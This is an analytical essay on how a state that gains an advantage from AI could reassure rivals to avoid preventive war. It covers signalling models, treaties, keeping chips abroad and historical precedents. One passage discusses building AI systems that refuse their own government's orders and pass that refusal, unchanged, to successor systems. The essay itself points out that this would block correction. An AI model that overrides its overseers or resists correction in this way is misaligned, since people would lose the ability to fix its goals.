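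Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of rising states in general. In the model, sunk costs had no strategic value. Public promises and limits on the state's own strength did reassure, because they reduced the commitment problem itself, not because they revealed anything about the state's motives.

Tying hands works the same way in Patell and Guest's account. If a state would lose at least V by breaking a promise, it will keep the promise even if it is aggressive, so its rival doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. This avoids some of the doubt about whether anyone can know a rival's intentions, but a penalty that large is hard to find.

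### Why a huge lead makes this harder

Patell and Guest name two obstacles. One is the power-shift problem, which is that a signal has to hold even after the state sending it has become overwhelmingly strong, when costs that once looked heavy may be trivial. If advanced AI made the American economy several times larger, a deposit that seems enormous today would be a small price for dominance.

The penalties for breaking a promise shrink as well. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, because a country might rather prosper through invention than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

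The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. Most signalling models assume that a state's character is fixed, but governments change, and power may change the people who hold it. Suppose p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it can dominate. Even a rival fully convinced of its present good intentions will refrain from preventive war only if

p ≤ (cost of the war) ÷ (cost of being dominated)

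If the rival counts war as a loss of 10 and domination as a loss of 100, war looks better to it than peace once it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. Inspecting a country's laboratories today does little to lower that estimate, because it shows what the present leaders have done rather than what future leaders will do.

### Removing the option to dominate

A state could also make itself unable to dominate its rival, whatever its later leaders wanted. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them even if their own government orders it. If the rival could be sure of the guarantee, it would no longer have reason to fear domination.

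Nobody can yet give such a guarantee, for several reasons:

- Developers cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse.
- The rival would have to verify the models it knows about and also be sure that there are no others, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.
- A model that refuses to design weapons might still produce ordinary research that somebody else turns into weapons. Blocking that research too would sacrifice much of what makes AI useful.
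- AI systems help to build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to build a successor without the same guarantee.

The last requirement, that a guarantee pass unchanged from one AI system to the next, also conflicts with safety. Researchers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and such a guarantee would prevent this by design. A malicious group could use the same technique to make its own principles permanent.

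### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest make their strongest case for restraint when they stop assuming the rival is certain of the worst. The rival's fear depends on several uncertain beliefs at once, so making it less confident in one of them can be enough to reassure it.

If war again counts as a loss of 10 and domination as a loss of 100, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. If it is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage, A has to convince it that the chance of misuse is under 10 per cent, which would take a remarkable signal. But if the rival sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that A would get it if so, its estimate of the chance of misuse only has to be below 40 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 10 per cent. If that estimate starts at 60 per cent, A has to lower it by about a third.

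The assurance may not need to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up in five years mainly needs to believe that the leader will show restraint for those five years.

This seems right, and it makes restraint look much more practical than the harder version of the problem does. But reassurance could stop working if AI progress removed the rival's other doubts. A rival who became convinced that a decisive advantage is possible, and that A is about to have it, would need far more reassurance from A than before.

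### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest separate measures a government could begin soon from more speculative ones. Most of the judgments about timing below follow theirs.

| Measure | Could a government begin now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public pledges | Yes | Easy to fake |
| Respect for sovereignty in the written rules that developers train their models to follow | Yes | Training is unreliable, and a government can change the rules |
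| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Yes | The next leader can replace them |
| A law requiring Congress's consent to a first strike | Yes, without new technology | Congress has not passed such bills before |
| Keeping chips in a third country | Possibly, but at a high political price | A dominant state could take them back |
| Chips that block particular uses | Not yet; designers thought in 2025 that the technology might need several years | Permitted research could still lead to weapons |
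| Weapons that cannot fire first | No | Both sides would try to deceive the sensors |
| Military assets that disable themselves if their owner strikes first | No | A false alarm could disarm an innocent country |

Talks do little by themselves, but governments would use them to negotiate the other measures. Regular talks also let each side notice if the other's aims start to change. The written rules bind companies, but rival governments may still care about them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated the game-playing systems of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

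The law on first strikes would need careful drafting. American presidents have ordered air strikes without Congress, in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, on the argument that these did not amount to war or hostilities in the legal sense. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation covered combat that was expected to last more than a week and involved members of the armed forces. An AI-enabled attack might fall outside those terms, because it could be over in minutes and involve no military personnel. Congress would also have to close gaps in the rules on covert action, which let a president tell only eight congressional leaders, or sometimes delay telling anyone in Congress.

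Putting chips abroad is the most interesting measure in the middle of the table. The owner could keep using them remotely, so it would not have to decide when the deposit ended, and the host could seize or destroy them if the owner attacked. To avoid losing them, the owner would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today. The barrier is mainly political, though, since remote computing is an ordinary business.

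The nearest precedent for a weapon that cannot fire first is the lock that prevents anyone from using an American nuclear weapon without authorisation, but that lock restrains individuals, not the government. A weapon designed never to strike first would need to recognise an attack correctly while its owner and its enemy both had reasons to fool it. Simpler limits, such as a missile that disables itself over a particular country's territory, would be easier to build and to agree on, but they would reassure a rival only if they covered a large part of the arsenal.

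None of these measures would help B much in April. B may do better with a signal unrelated to how it got the model. Its engineers could use the model to find flaws in software that both countries rely on, and report them to the makers. A security-seeking B would lose little, because the repairs would protect its own systems too, while an expansionist B would give up ways into A's networks. B could report only the minor flaws and keep the serious ones secret, but A could roughly check for this by counting how many of the serious flaws its own laboratories find had already appeared in B's reports.

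### The objection from appeasement

Many people will suspect that reassuring a rival means making concessions to it, and Germany in the 1930s is the obvious warning against that. In Fuerst's account, Germany saw that France was unwilling to take preventive action and exploited this by sending troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and then annexing the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia.

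He contrasts this with 1949 to 1955, when West Germany was again growing stronger and France was anxious about it. This time the West German government feared that France would act to stop its rise, so it reassured France by joining the European Coal and Steel Community and accepting limited rearmament within the Western alliance. Fuerst's model predicts both outcomes. A rising state reassures its neighbour when it fears preventive action, and may turn to coercion when it sees that the neighbour expects to lose more than it would gain by acting. On this view reassurance and firmness are compatible, because B has more reason to reassure an A that could act against a hostile B.

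Patell and Guest answer the objection differently. Restraint is meant to benefit the country that practises it by making a disastrous war less likely, and the country gives up only its ability to destroy a rival's independence. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Handing over the Sudetenland, by contrast, made Germany stronger. A could promise not to launch a first strike while keeping all of its defences.

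But a rival could use its fears to bargain for assurances about trade, allies or territory as well. Patell and Guest list this as an unsolved problem and suggest focusing on commitments that are useful only for meeting reasonable demands, such as sovereignty.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* uses a formal model, illustrated with British policy before the First World War, to show that a government that rewards every cooperative act gives hostile rivals a reason to cooperate for show. In the earlier example, accepting an inspection left an expansionist B worse off by 2. If A rewarded acceptance with chips worth 3, an expansionist B would come out ahead by 1 and accept. A would then learn nothing about B's intentions from the acceptance, and would have given up the chips. If A gives smaller rewards, it learns more about B but loses some of the cooperation that even a hostile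 B would have offered.

### Whether reassurance looks weak

Gestures that require sacrifice can also damage the leader who makes them. In Russia in Global Affairs' *Forty Years After*, one contributor to a discussion of Gorbachev's legacy writes that many people now consider him naive, and that others in international politics often see naivety as weakness. A leader who remembers this may prefer a signal that requires no sacrifice.

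Unfortunately, reassurance may persuade a rival because it puts the leader who offers it at political risk. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers believe a rival's reassurance when the rival's leaders have put their own positions at risk. Fuerst cites the political scientist Janice Stein on Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem. Sadat could not undo the visit, and it aroused opposition in Egypt and other Arab countries. A leader who was only pretending to want peace would have had little reason to accept those consequences.

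Looking weak to a hostile rival is a more serious risk than looking weak at home. That risk depends on whether the gesture gives the rival something to exploit. If A gives up a secret weapon that could only be used in a surprise attack, B has nothing new to exploit. If A closes half its laboratories, an expansionist B will probably take advantage. Some gestures may also alarm the rival they are meant to calm. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons could lead a rival to suspect that such weapons are coming.

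### After a change of leader

Any measure that depends on particular people can end when they leave office. Suppose a restrained government has a 3 per cent chance each year of turning aggressive. The cumulative risk is 8.7 per cent over three years, which the rival can accept under the earlier threshold of 10 per cent, but it rises to 11.5 per cent over four. The good character of today's leaders therefore won't reassure a rival that expects to be dominated in year five.

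Continuing talks help somewhat, because they let the rival reassess each new government. A law is better, because repealing it would be public and take time, which would warn the rival. But a warning helps only a rival that can still respond, and a state close to a decisive advantage might leave it very little time. Keeping chips in another country would be a stronger restraint than a law, because a new president with a loyal Congress could repeal a law in weeks but would still have to get the chips back.
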